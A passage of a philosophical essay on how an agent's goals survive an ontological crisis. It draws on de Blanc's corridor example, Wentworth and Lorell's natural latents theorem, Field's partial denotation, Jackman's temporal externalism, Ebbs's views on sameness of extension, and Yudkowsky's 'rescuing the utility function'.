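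But a latent variable belongs to a model, and the model may be wrong. For example, a person can value the happiness of ghosts. Wentworth's pointers problem is to say which features of the world or variables in another model, if any, correspond to the latent variables in an agent's model. He thinks some of these latent variables must correspond to something real. Even an alien could notice that examining one tree gives information about other trees, so the pattern people call "tree" is not just a human invention.

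Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this thought into a theorem. They begin with the possibility, which they associate with Quine, that two models make the same predictions but have very different internal structures. They counter that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so a baby must have mostly worked out the possible referents before it hears the word. They also cite signs that separately trained neural networks develop similar internal representations. These observations suggest that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts, but do not show under what conditions they must.

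The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Alice's latent variable is Λ_A and Bob's is Λ_B. Alice wants to be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses, subject to two assumptions. The first is that they agree about the probabilities of two observable things, X₁ and X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Alice's model) = P(X₁, X₂ | Bob's model)

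The second assumption, mediation, is that each agent's latent variable fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂. For both Λ_A and Λ_B,

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

For example, the first rolls of a loaded die are evidence about later rolls, but only because they are evidence about how the die is loaded. Once we know how it is loaded, the early rolls don't help us predict the later ones any better.

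Alice can then be sure of translation if and only if her variable also satisfies a condition called redundancy, which means that someone could work out its value from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone:

Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour of a bicycle is roughly redundant in this sense, because almost any small patch of a photograph of it shows the colour. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent.

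The exact case has a short proof. Once we fix the value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant. So Alice's variable is a function of Bob's. For the converse, Bob could have used either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. If Alice's variable is to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is redundancy.

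Let Alice be the agent before its ontological crisis and Bob the same agent afterwards. The theorem then provides a bridge map, which is a function from new values to old ones. If U assigned numbers to the values of Λ_A, the agent can apply U to the output of this map. The two models determine the map uniquely except at values that have probability zero, whereas de Blanc's map is the best of several imperfect candidates.

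Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell prove a version of the theorem in which small departures from the conditions lead to only small losses in translation. In their example, Carol knows nothing about how biased a coin is. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always match, so either batch alone nearly determines the first result. If she has seen only the second batch, her average uncertainty about the first result is 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knew the coin's bias would have an average uncertainty about the first result of at most about 0.12 bits.

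### Heat, corridors and missing friends

Temperature is one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples of an approximate natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium, any medium-sized region gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and the detailed states of two well-separated regions are nearly independent once the temperature is known. This helps the agent that believed in a heat fluid, and de Blanc's agent, whose goal was to keep a region at a certain temperature. If the old and new theories agree about the thermometer readings in two corners of a room, and each has a natural latent for these readings, then each latent is a function of the other. "20 degrees" in the old theory therefore has a definite counterpart in the new one, even if the heat fluid doesn't exist.

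The corridor is easy to test, though it is not one of their examples. Let X₁ be the number of steps from the agent's square to the left end, and X₂ the number of steps to the right end. In the old model the two numbers always add up to three, so either one determines the agent's position, and position was therefore a natural latent. In the new model they always add up to four.

| Square | Steps to the left end | Steps to the right end |
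|---|---|---|
| C, in the old model | 2 | 1 |
| Square 3 of five | 2 | 2 |
| Square 4 of five | 3 | 1 |

The two models disagree about X₁ and X₂, and no pair of numbers is possible in both. The theorem's first assumption therefore fails, and the theorem guarantees nothing about C. In the old model, C could be found from either end only because the agent falsely believed that the two distances add up to three. This belief made "C" look like an excellent candidate for translation, and the agent could not have detected the error from inside its old model.

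The agent in de Blanc's original example wants to stand at the right end, and this goal is easier to translate. Suppose the agent looks around twice without moving, and both models give it the same chances of seeing the left end, the right end or neither. The agent can tell from either look whether it is at the right end, so that fact is part of a natural latent over the two looks, and the agent can translate its goal. The two looks cannot help an agent that wanted to stand at C, because it sees the same thing from B.

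Wentworth and Lorell allow the agents to disagree about other observations, as long as they agree about X₁ and X₂, and about how to divide the observations into these two parts. They suggest that scientists could use the theorem to check whether their concepts will survive in future theories, as Newtonian gravity survives in general relativity. This would work where the old theory's predictions were right. But a discovery often causes an ontological crisis because it overturns the predictions the old goal relied on.

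There may also be no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be worked out from each observable separately and accounts for the whole connection between them. The missing friend's happiness may have left no trace, in which case nobody can work it out from any observation. The theorem then does not guarantee that a later model will contain anything from which to recover it, even though Wentworth used such examples to show that people's values go beyond what they can observe.

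The theorem also does not connect words with variables. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate still have to find out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world, which is much the same as the qua problem. The theorem cannot settle Quine's question about rabbits either. If one agent's variable records the presence of a rabbit and another's records the presence of a rabbit stage, each variable is a function of the other. The two are therefore equivalent under the theorem, which is enough for an agent that only wants to find the rabbit again.

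### A cake that was never baked

When nothing in the new ontology corresponds to the old goal, the causal theory has no sample to work with and the theorem has no variable to recover. Yet the old goal may have had a definite meaning. In a comment on a post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo about which values survive a change of ontology, Thane Ruthenis compared a believer who loses faith with a child whose mother has promised to bake a cake. When the child learns that she was too busy to bake it, his beliefs change, but he still likes cake. Ruthenis argued that people who stop believing in God would likewise still value such a being if one existed, and that they have learned only that the world suits their values less well than they had thought.

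Others objected that God is not like the cake. The cake's value to the child doesn't depend on whether the cake exists, but a believer may think that everything else is good only because God exists or commands it. Ruthenis answered that someone who values things because God says to value them has instrumental values, which serve a deeper one. A believer who loses faith gives up the instrumental values and keeps the deeper one. He also thought that people can be surprised to learn their own values, as a realist about past goals would expect.

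The agent may have had only one deeper value, which nothing in the world can satisfy. One participant described a robot that cares only about pleasure and learns that no being in its universe can feel anything. Ruthenis accepted that the universe would be worthless to this robot and saw no difficulty for his view. But the robot's old utility function then gives every possible future the same number, so it has no reason to do one thing rather than another, even though the realist can say exactly what the robot's goal meant.

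The child has more options, since he can bake a cake himself. One participant pointed out that he can't bake one for an evening that has already passed, so he satisfies a similar wish and not the original one. The same participant thought a god may be harder to lose than a cake, because a person can go on caring about a god as an idea, much as mathematicians care about infinite numbers that correspond to nothing physical. But that would be a poor substitute for a believer who wanted an actual god to be pleased with her.

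Ruthenis's comparison works best if "God" has a descriptive meaning, so that it is clear what sort of being would have satisfied the goal. Lewis could accept this, since he thought gods exist in other possible worlds, though he hoped there were none in ours. Kripke's view of invented kinds is less helpful to the comparison. He held that finding the bones of animals that fitted every story about unicorns would not show that unicorns had existed, because the stories had no connection with those animals. If "the god" works in the same way, even a being that matched everything the believer had been taught might not be the one she had wanted to please.

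The most radical reply to Ruthenis was that the believer's values don't survive because a different agent has taken over, even though the person is the same. A committed believer often cannot imagine life without faith and would not accept the later unbeliever as a legitimate successor. Ruthenis, unconvinced, answered that religions encourage their followers to think this way, and that the former believer may look back and deny that anything so drastic happened. He thought that losing a whole picture of the world, and all the plans built on it, is dramatic enough, and that the person's deepest values guide the rebuilding.

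This disagreement is partly about whether there has been one agent or two, and causal theories don't settle that. A realist can grant that one agent has replaced another, because there is still a fact about what the first one wanted. But if the former believer is a new agent, she may learn exactly what the old goal meant and have no more reason to pursue it than a stranger's goal.

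## Whether the old goal was partly open or was settled later

The agent's old goal of standing at C ruled out most of the longer corridor. C could have been square 3 or square 4, but nobody would say it was square 1. Realists look for something that determined which of the two it was, and followers of Quine deny that anything did. Two views fall between these. One is that the old goal was definite about some squares and open about others. The other is that what the agent did after its discovery helped to settle which square it had meant before.

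### Newton's "mass"

The American philosopher Hartry Field proposed the first view in 1973, using the word "mass" as his example. In Newton's physics, a body has one mass. In Einstein's special theory of relativity, two quantities have a claim to the name. Rest mass is what one measures when the body is not moving, and it is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass increases with speed. For a body of rest mass m moving at speed v, where c is the speed of light, the relativistic mass is

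M = m / √(1 − v²/c²)

A body with a rest mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg at 0.6 of the speed of light, because √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8 and 1/0.8 = 1.25. In a car travelling at 30 metres per second, the same body's two masses differ by about five trillionths of a gram. Newtonians used the word "mass" only for bodies whose two masses were practically equal.

They also held two doctrines about mass. One was that a body's mass does not depend on its speed, which is true of rest mass but not of relativistic mass. The other was that momentum is mass times velocity. If we measure speed as a fraction of the speed of light, the body in the example has a momentum of 0.75, which is its relativistic mass times its velocity (1.25 × 0.6). Using its rest mass instead gives only 0.6. Neither quantity satisfies both doctrines at high speeds, just as neither square 3 nor square 4 is at both of the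 distances that the agent expected of C.

Field concluded that nothing made Newton's word refer to just one of the two quantities. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought we should see the word as partially referring to both. He called this relation between a term and each of its candidate referents "partial denotation".

This lets us say which Newtonian claims were true. An interpretation is admissible if it assigns each word something that the word at least partially denotes. Under the resulting rule, which Jackman (1999) describes in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible interpretation, false if it is false on every one, and neither if the interpretations disagree. "The Earth has more mass than the Moon" was therefore true when a Newtonian wrote it. Each of the two doctrines was neither true nor false,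 but a Newtonian who asserted both in one sentence said something false, because no single quantity satisfies both.

Field returned to the subject in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* with the older expression "heavier than". Before Newton, nobody distinguished having more mass from having more weight, and the two almost always go together at the Earth's surface. Suppose an object on the Moon has more mass than an object on Earth but weighs less. Field held that there is no fact about whether it is heavier in the old sense. If it had both more mass and more weight, it would definitely be heavier.

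One could say instead that such words referred to nothing. Field objected that people before Newton would then never have said anything true when they called one thing heavier than another, which is hard to believe. Or one could say that Newton's word referred to some third thing. In a passage that appears in *Meaning spaces*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that Newtonian and Einsteinian mass have different referents, and that we must not equate them even at low speeds, where we can measure them in the same way. But if relativity is true, it is hard to see what third thing Newton's word could have referred to.

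### Whether "mass" meant rest mass all along

The philosophers John Earman and Arthur Fine replied to Field in 1977 that "mass" had denoted rest mass all along. Newton's definition gives this some support, because he called mass the quantity of matter in a body, and a body does not seem to gain matter by speeding up. On this reading, Newton was right that mass doesn't depend on speed but wrong about momentum at high speeds.

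We can even keep Newton's law of momentum within relativity. A moving clock runs slow, so a clock travelling with the body at 0.6 of the speed of light advances only 0.8 seconds for each second on the observer's clock. If we define the body's velocity as the distance the observer measures divided by the time on the travelling clock, the velocity is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Multiplying this by the body's rest mass of 1 kg gives the correct momentum, 0.75. Both of Newton's doctrines are then true of rest mass.

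However, this only moves the choice from "mass" to "velocity". Newtonians timed moving bodies with clocks that stayed beside the observer and had no reason to distinguish these from clocks that travelled with the body. We can take "mass" as rest mass and "velocity" as distance per second on the travelling clock, or "mass" as relativistic mass and "velocity" as distance per second on the observer's clock. The law of momentum is true on both interpretations. Field allows for such cases, because on his view the interpretations of different words can depend on one another.

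Physicists' later preferences might favour rest mass, but they bear on what Newton meant only if later usage can affect earlier meaning. Petkov's *On Relativistic Mass* defends relativistic mass but quotes a 1948 letter in which Einstein advised against using any mass other than rest mass. This advice concerns how physicists should talk after relativity.

Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, says such disputes are hard to settle because nothing seems to decide which of a theory's assumptions define its terms. He thinks this imprecision makes reference indeterminate only in special cases. If being the quantity of matter is part of the definition of "mass" and the law of momentum is not, Earman and Fine are probably right. But their reply would not apply to the corridor, because the agent had no further description of C comparable to "quantity of matter". It had only C's two distances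 from the ends, and neither was a better candidate for the definition.

### A goal with two readings

On Field's view, "C" partially denoted square 3 and partially denoted square 4. His rule then sorts the agent's old beliefs as follows.

| Old belief | If C is square 3 | If C is square 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C is not at either end | True | True | True |
| C is two steps from the left end | True | False | Neither |
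| C is one step from the right end | False | True | Neither |
| C is two steps from the left end and one step from the right end | False | False | False |

The same rule applies to the goal, which was definitely not to stand in square 1, 2 or 5. There is no answer to whether standing in square 3 would satisfy it, or to whether standing in square 4 would. If "C" were instead treated like "jade", standing in either square would definitely satisfy the goal. The agent has two candidate utility functions, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), and needs some further rule to choose between them.

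How much trouble this causes depends on the goal. An agent that wants to stand at C cannot do so on both readings at once, but if the agent had wanted to stay away from C, it could have satisfied its goal on both readings by going to square 1, 2 or 5.

Another agent, from work on ontological crises, faces a similar problem. It believes in Newton's physics and wants to maximise pleasure over time. Then it learns relativity, on which moving clocks can disagree and there is no single time for everyone. Depending on how its goal carries over, it might send happy people off at nearly the speed of light or forbid them to move.

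Suppose a woman has 40 years left to live by her own clock and will be equally happy throughout. If she travels at 0.6 of the speed of light, these years will last 50 years by clocks on Earth. An agent that counts time on Earth clocks will then credit her with 50 years of pleasure, and with more if she travels faster, while an agent that counts time on her clock will credit her with 40 years however she travels. But if the second agent's goal covers only the next ten years on Earth, it will want her to stay there, because her clock would advance by only eight years if she spent that time travelling.

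These readings agree for most purposes. If the woman spent all 40 years in a passenger jet, her speed would make them differ by less than a thousandth of a second. On both readings, the agent should cure a painful disease and prefer a long happy life to a short one. Its old goal was therefore definite about nearly everything it could do before anyone built very fast spaceships, and it can make those decisions before anyone settles what "time" meant.

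One could also argue, as Earman and Fine did about mass, that the goal had always concerned time on a person's own clock. Pleasure is something people feel, and the woman doesn't feel more of it just because more time passes on Earth. This argument is plausible if the agent's makers valued pleasure for how it feels. But if the program contains only an instruction to add up pleasure over a variable called "time", and not the makers' reasons for it, the agent is in much the same position as with C.

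### A fact nobody could discover

A realist may object to the idea of an open goal. The realist would argue that standing in square 3 either would have satisfied the old goal or would not have, and whichever is true is a fact. So there must be a fact about square 3, even if nobody can discover it.

Field discusses an argument of this form that Timothy Williamson has used about vague words such as "rich". Field finds its conclusion "beyond belief" because it treats questions that have no answer as if they had a hidden one. He draws a comparison with a disagreement between the physicists Hendrik Lorentz and Albert Einstein about whether two distant events happen at the same time in an absolute sense. Both agreed that nobody could find out, but Lorentz thought there was a fact of the matter and Einstein thought there wasn't. If every unanswerable question had a hidden answer, their disagreement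 would make no sense.

One way to resist the argument is to apply the rule about admissible interpretations. "Standing in square 3 would satisfy the goal or it would not" is true because it is true on both readings of "C". But "Standing in square 3 would satisfy the goal" is true on only one reading, and its denial is true only on the other. The realist's first premise can therefore be true even though neither half of it is true.

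Field also answers Quine's puzzle about one's own language. Before its crisis, the agent could say with complete confidence that "C" refers to C, which seems to imply that "C" had only one referent. Field argues that the word "refers" is open too, and that its readings depend on those of "C". On the reading where C is square 3, "refers" links the letter with square 3, and on the other reading it links the letter with square 4. "'C' refers to C" is true on both readings, so the agent was right, but its confidence was no evidence that the letter had a single referent.

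The philosopher Stephen Leeds accepts indeterminacy in the words of past theories but denies that it makes sense to attribute it to our own. Field replies that we sometimes have good reason to suspect our own words of it. For example, the Ricci tensor is a quantity in Einstein's theory of gravity, which physicists generally expect a quantum theory of gravity to replace. "The Ricci tensor" may therefore now be in the position of "mass" before 1905. If Field is right, the agent's new goal may be open too, in ways that only another discovery would reveal.

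### Aeroplanes on an island

In 1982 the philosopher Mark Wilson described islanders who have never seen an aeroplane. If they first see one flying overhead, they call it a bird. If they first come across one on the ground, with people inside, they call it a house. Either way, they think they are using the word as they always have.

In Jackman's version of the story, every bird on the island flies and nothing else does, and an islander called Edwin has a word for them, "ave". Edwin believes that all aves are living things and that only aves can fly. When he first sees aeroplanes in the sky, he calls them aves without hesitation. Later he watches one land and concludes that not all aves are alive. If he had first seen an aeroplane on the ground, he would have denied that it was an ave, and on seeing it take off he would have concluded that aves are not the only things that can fly. In the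 first case he thinks he has always meant *flying thing*, and in the second *bird*. He does not think he has changed the word's meaning in either case.

Wilson thought that such cases arise "in virtually every case of enlargement of our world view through scientific progress". Jackman gives a real example. Around 1820, naturalists gave the name "Grant's zebra" to a type of zebra in Kenya. A few years later, they gave the name "Chapman's zebra" to a different-looking type from what is now Zimbabwe. They discovered only afterwards that the two types interbreed near the Zambezi River and shade into each other. If they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species. Kenyan zebras have striped feet and Zimbabwean ones do not, so "Grant's zebra has striped feet" would then have been false.

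Jackman defends temporal externalism, the view that what people mean by a word can depend partly on how they or others use it later. He models time as branching from each moment into many possible histories. A word's meaning is settled at a moment if it is the same in every history that passes through that moment. In 1820 the meaning of "Grant's zebra" was not settled. But relative to the history that actually followed, the name already referred to the Kenyan type in 1820, and it is now settled that it did.

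A later change in how people use a word does not always reveal what they meant by it earlier. Jackman calls the consistent usage that people reach after a discovery an equilibrium. An equilibrium can reveal their earlier meaning only if it keeps enough of their firmly held beliefs and usual applications of the word, and no rival keeps significantly more. "Girl" once applied to boys as well as girls, but nobody infers from today's usage that earlier speakers misapplied the word. Similarly, if the corridor agent began to call square 1 "C", it would have changed the meaning of the letter.

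Squares 3 and 4 both seem to be possible outcomes of this kind. The agent may choose square 3 if it explores from the left and square 4 if it explores from the right, and Jackman's view implies that it will be right in each case about what it had meant. If the agent's program made it adopt de Blanc's bridge map whenever it discovered the fifth square, it would choose square 4 in every history that included the discovery, and among those histories the meaning would not have depended on chance.

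### Accidents and self-knowledge

Many people find it incredible that what someone meant in 1820 could depend on where other people happened to travel in 1823. Jackman admits that his view is counterintuitive but denies that it involves the future causing the past. If John buys a lottery ticket that wins five days later, he bought the winning ticket, although the draw did not change his purchase. Similarly, Edwin's later usage rules out the histories in which he had meant *flying thing*, without making him start to mean *bird* ten years earlier.

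Jackman's main defence is that most philosophers of language already accept that facts outside a speaker's mind affect what she means. Kripke appealed to past uses of a name, and Burge to how other members of a community use a word, and a speaker may know nothing about either. Jackman argues that it would be arbitrary to count a linguistic practice only up to the moment of speaking, because later remarks will belong to the same practice.

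He gives a similar answer to the objection that people could not know what they mean if it depended on the future. They don't know everything about their surroundings or their community's history either, so anyone who has reconciled that ignorance with self-knowledge can use the same solution here. This is a fair reply to followers of Burge, who hold that a thought about one's own thought automatically shares its content. It will not persuade someone who thinks Burge's view already leaves people too ignorant of their own minds. The cases also differ, because a woman who uses "water" without knowing its formula could in principle have a sample analysed, but if the future is open, the earlier agent could not have discovered which square it meant by any investigation at the time.

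Jessica Brown objected in 2000 that temporal externalism does not fit how people treat words, since we let experts correct our use of a word but do not defer to speakers who have not been born. Jackman (2005), in *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, replies that whether we defer to later usage depends on why it changed. "Zipper" was once a brand name, and the brand was so successful that people came to use the word for all such fasteners. Nobody would conclude that earlier speakers were wrong to use it more narrowly. But people stopped calling whales fish because they discovered that whales are more like mammals, and we do think earlier speakers were wrong. Jackman says that if he could see three years ahead and found that scientists no longer classified a certain substance as a protein, he would take this as evidence that it isn't a protein now.

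This distinction explains why we defer to discoveries and not to fashions, but it does not fully answer the worry about accidents. When Edwin learns about aeroplanes, he has a good reason to give up one of his two beliefs, but no comparable reason to give up one rather than the other, since either change would make his beliefs consistent. The order in which he saw the aeroplanes explains his choice but does not justify it. The agent that explores from the left is in the same position. It has discovered that C cannot be at both of the old distances from the ends, but not that C is square 3.

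*Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019) makes the narrower claim that temporal externalism can be true of some words for natural kinds, which would leave out "C". *Relativism, metasemantics, and the future* (2020) applies the idea to assertions and beliefs more generally, and holds that a speaker's later retractions help determine what she had asserted. On this view, if the agent retracted its old claim that C was one step from the right end, the retraction would be part of what made C square 3.

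### Where the two views disagree

According to Jackman, Wilson suggested an account like Field's for his islanders, and thought that evidence about a word's meaning should come from what a community does at the time. On such an account, "ave" partially denoted birds and partially denoted flying things until Edwin saw an aeroplane, when its meaning changed and it came to denote only one of the two. Jackman thinks that the meaning stayed the same and that Edwin was right to say so.

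Field and Jackman disagree about what was true before the discovery. Suppose Edwin believed early on that all aves are living things, and aeroplanes already existed elsewhere. On Field's account, the belief was neither true nor false, because it was true of birds but not of all flying things, and nothing Edwin does later will change this. On Jackman's account, if Edwin later calls aeroplanes aves, the belief was false all along.

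In the corridor, the two accounts give different answers about what "C" referred to before the discovery.

| What happened later | Partial denotation | Temporal externalism |
|---|---|---|
| The agent explored from the left and chose square 3 | Partly square 3, partly square 4 | Square 3 |
| The agent explored from the right and chose square 4 | Partly square 3, partly square 4 | Square 4 |
| Someone copied the agent, and the copies chose different squares | Partly square 3, partly square 4 | Nothing determinate |
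| Someone switched the agent off before the discovery | Partly square 3, partly square 4 | Nothing determinate |

The third row applies what Jackman says about communities that split. If two groups of islanders used "ave" in different ways, neither group would be entitled to say what their ancestors had meant. For this case and the last one, he is willing to adopt Field's rule. He also thinks Newton's "mass" can be understood as a split, since physicists later distinguished two quantities.

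The two accounts differ on whether the agent's past trips succeeded. Consider again the agent that made five trips to C from each end, so that five trips ended in square 3 and five in square 4. On Field's account, no fact settles whether a given trip reached the goal. On Jackman's account, five of the trips did, but which five depends on what the agent did after it discovered the extra square.

One advantage Jackman claims for his view is that it distinguishes meanings that a discovery can still settle from those that nothing will settle, whereas Field's account treats both as indeterminate. His view also matches the judgement of speakers who are sure they have not changed the subject. He concedes that there may be no conclusive reason to prefer either account, because the word "meaning" may itself have no settled interpretation. Someone who equates what people mean with how they are now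 disposed to use their words will side with Field.

Jackman's view offers less help than it seems to for an agent that has just discovered the fifth square and wants to remain faithful to its old goal. Edwin never wonders what to call the aeroplane, but the agent has noticed two possibilities and is asking which one it meant. If its answer helps settle what it meant, it can choose either square and be right, so what it meant gives it no reason to choose one over the other.

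## Views on which the agent needs no fact about its old goal

If the agent would be right about what it had meant whichever square it chose, it may decide that the question was pointless. It needs a goal to use from now on, and perhaps it can have one without finding out what the old goal meant. Deflationism about past goals is the view that saying what an old goal meant is translating it into one's present terms, and that the translation states no further fact. Philosophers have defended a similar view about words. Writers on artificial agents have also proposed goal-revision rules that don't depend on what the old goal meant.

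### Truth for words one understands

Deflationists about truth think there is little to say about it beyond sentences such as "'Every bottle is empty' is true if and only if every bottle is empty". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth*, they resist the idea that truth is a substantive property. On the disquotational version, calling a sentence true is just asserting it without the quotation marks. They treat reference the same way, so all there is to say about what "David Ortiz" refers to is that it refers to David Ortiz.

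Field defended a view of this kind in 1994, about twenty years after his paper on Newton's "mass". Heck explains in *Disquotation, Translation, and Context-Dependence* that the view uses two notions of truth, one pure and one extended. The pure notion applies only to sentences one understands. Someone who knows no Polish can't apply it to "Śnieg jest biały", because removing the quotation marks leaves her with a sentence she doesn't understand. She can apply the extended notion, on which the Polish sentence is true if it translates into a sentence she understands that is true in the pure sense. The standards for a good translation are practical, as they were for Quine, so several translations may be equally acceptable.

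On this account, a speaker has to translate her own past words, just as she has to translate Polish. What "that woman" refers to depends on who says it and when, so strictly speaking the pure notion applies only to what the speaker is saying now. Her translation of yesterday's remarks is usually homophonic, and she doesn't notice it.

For the agent in the corridor, "C referred to square 4" then means only that "square 4" is an acceptable translation of "C". If "square 3" is equally acceptable, there is nothing more to find out. This view is close to George's reading of Quine, and unlike partial denotation it posits no relation between the letter and the squares. It also faces Soames's complaint that what someone meant shouldn't depend on another person's vocabulary. *Against Disquotation* points out a similar mismatch in the basic idea. If the sentence "Snow is white" did not exist, snow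 could still be white, but the sentence could not be true.

Heck argues that Field cannot use translation in place of reference. Suppose a woman in a crowded restaurant gestures towards the bar and says "That woman is a great musician". To translate her remark, a listener has to repeat it while indicating the pianist Yoko Miwa, because that is who the speaker was talking about. So a relation between the speaker and Miwa seems to make the translation correct. If we can describe this relation without mentioning translation, it is the sort of reference that Field hoped to avoid. Field suggested that facts about the speaker's internal processing, such as which mental files she associates with her words, might be enough to make the translation correct. Heck replies that the speaker may never have seen or heard of Miwa before.

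Field's defender could say instead that the correct translation is whichever makes best sense of the speaker. Heck answers that we cannot make sense of anyone with a translation manual alone. If a list pairs "Big Papi" with "David Ortiz", a reader who has heard neither name learns only that both names belong to the same person. To understand people who use the nickname, she has to know who that person is.

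For an agent that already uses its new words and only has to walk to a square, the restaurant example matters more than the point about manuals. If a programmer had pointed at a square and typed "stand there", a good translation would have to respect where she pointed. Heck would say this defeats a deflationary theory of reference. But a deflationist about past goals can accept that pointing constrains translation in such cases and still deny that every goal involves something like pointing, since the corridor agent has only a table of four numbers.

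### Taking old words at face value

Ebbs (2004), in *Words and Truth*, agrees with Field that we understand reference through our own words, but thinks making everything else depend on a choice of translation gives up too much. When a friend says her ring is gold, or we read a jeweller's remark about gold from 1650, we assume that their word "gold" applies to the same things as ours. Without these judgements we could not say that we disagree with the jeweller, or that chemists have discovered something about gold since his time. If the judgements express only a preference for matching words that look alike, as Ebbs takes Quine to imply, then whether anyone has made a discovery is subjective too.

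Ebbs tests the idea with gold and platinum. Chemists discovered platinum in the mid-18th century and called it "white gold", partly because it dissolves in *aqua regia*, a mixture of acids that also dissolves gold. Ebbs imagines a planet exactly like Earth until 1650, when its inhabitants find large deposits of platinum in their South Africa. Their chemists apply the acid test and call the metal gold, and everyone makes coins of it. Later chemists there conclude that gold comes in two kinds, the elements with atomic numbers 78 and 79. People on each planet believe that their own word "gold" has always applied to the same things.

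Suppose that in 1649 John Locke and his double on another planet each pointed to hills that contained platinum but no gold, and said that the hills held huge deposits of gold. We would say that Locke was wrong, and people on the other planet would say that his double was right. Yet in 1649 the two men used the word "gold" in the same way and had the same dispositions. What either would have said about platinum depended on the order in which he met the evidence.

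Most philosophers would conclude that at least one community is mistaken about its own past. Ebbs argued in 2000 that we should instead give up the principle that use determines what a word applies to. According to Yokoyama's *On Ebbs's Idea of Sameness of Extension across Time* (2005), Ebbs relies on an analogy. Many philosophers already deny that one speaker's mind determines what her words apply to, because that view would conflict with taking her contemporaries' words at face value. Ebbs thinks they should also deny that a community's use up to a given time determines it, because that view would conflict with taking earlier speakers at face value. He concludes that Locke and his double used different words, although the words had the same spelling and use. He considers judgements of sameness factual even though no independent facts determine them.

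Jackman also lets each community be right about its past, but he thinks later use helps make it right. Ebbs (2004), in *Words and Truth in Practice*, objects that we would first have to know which later utterances are uses of the same word, and that we can know this only through our practice. The two views differ about an agent that never reaches the discovery. Ebbs says that if English had died out in 1650, "gold" would still have applied only to element 79, because anyone who describes that possibility is talking about our word. Similarly, an agent that now calls square 3 "C" could say that its goal would have been square 3 even if someone had switched it off before it found the fifth square. On Jackman's view, nothing would have determined which square the goal was.

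Ebbs's planet is less strange than it sounds, because jade has a similar history. The Chinese word for jade, *yu*, applied only to nephrite until people in China encountered jadeite in the 18th century, and people still take it for granted that what *yu* applies to has not changed.

Yokoyama's main objection is that common sense doesn't always favour taking words at face value. If a friend looks at a beech and says "What a nice elm", Ebbs would say that he has mistaken one tree for another. But Davidson described a friend who sees a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome yawl, a similar boat with its smaller sail in a different position. If his eyesight is good, it seems more natural to think he uses "yawl" for what we call a ketch. One could interpret Locke the same way and say he was right, because "gold" in his day covered platinum too. Yokoyama still thinks it useful to begin from shared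 practice, since it gives the two sides some common ground.

Ebbs advises trusting judgements of sameness unless the context gives a good reason not to. This suits an agent that goes on talking about heat after learning what heat is, but not the agent in the corridor. The fifth square gives that agent a good reason to doubt, and it has no unreflective judgement about "C" to rely on.

### Rescuing the value of warmth

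The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky starts from values instead of words. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, he asks how people should feel about something they value when they learn what it consists of. He models his answer on an old rule in science that a new theory must still account for what people already observe. For example, astronomers who put the Sun at the centre still had to explain why it appears to rise.

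Imagine people who value warmth for its own sake. They want the world to be warm, not just to feel warm themselves. Scientists suggest that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The people picture particles bumping into each other, feel nothing pleasant, and reject the suggestion. Then the scientists prove it. The people might now despair, believing that there is no heat anywhere, only particles that cause an illusion of it. Or they might conclude that heat is real and consists of moving particles, just as a sock is real and consists of threads. In that case they should learn to feel about moving particles as they have always felt about warmth.

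Yudkowsky argues that despair depends on a value judgement that physics does not supply. Physics shows that heat is not one of the basic ingredients of the universe, but not that only basic ingredients can be valuable. People's emotions attach to the picture of the world they were born with. Nobody could reasonably expect this picture to match the lowest level of physics, so anyone who insisted on a match was bound to be disappointed.

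His principle is that if X turns out to consist of Y, one should by default value Y as one valued X. To defend it, he compares three agents. The first has just learned what heat is and knows that it is confused. The second has stopped caring about warmth. The third values molecular motion as it once valued warmth. The second and third are both consistent, and neither wants to become like the other, so a desire for consistency doesn't settle which one the confused agent should become. Arguments for valuing warmth won't persuade the second agent, just as arguments for valuing paperclips wouldn't persuade most people, and arguments for dropping warmth won't persuade the third.

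Yudkowsky therefore addresses the confused agent, which still has its feelings about warmth and has not yet chosen any firm principles. He suggests that ending up valuing nothing doesn't seem sensible. He also asks people to imagine that they had always known what heat is and had never been told to be upset about it. They would probably have grown up valuing it without any fuss. He admits that these are appeals to intuition and calls his principle normative, meaning that it concerns what agents should value, not what they valued before.

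A causal theorist of reference would say that "heat" always referred to molecular motion. The agent that no longer values warmth could agree and still not care about molecular motion, so a fact about the old word would not settle what to value. The agent that still values warmth can follow Yudkowsky's principle without any theory of reference, but it needs to know that heat consists of molecular motion. This premise links an old term to a new one, and here it comes from physics. The corridor agent has no comparable source for a premise about what C consists of.

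### When the thing valued splits

Yudkowsky's default weakens when X turns out to be more than one thing. Suppose people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of fires as a single thing. On learning that the two differ, they might decide that there are two valuable kinds of warmth, or they might feel differently about one of them. Yudkowsky allows for both responses and accepts that it is then less obvious what people should value in place of X.

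The corridor case is harder than the case of peppers and fires. People had already enjoyed both peppers and fires, so they can go on valuing both without adding anything, but the agent believed in only one C. If squares 3 and 4 both inherit its value, the agent is treating "C" like "jade". If only one of them inherits it, the default doesn't determine which. Imagining that the agent had always known about five squares doesn't help, because its programmer would then have had to write a different utility function.

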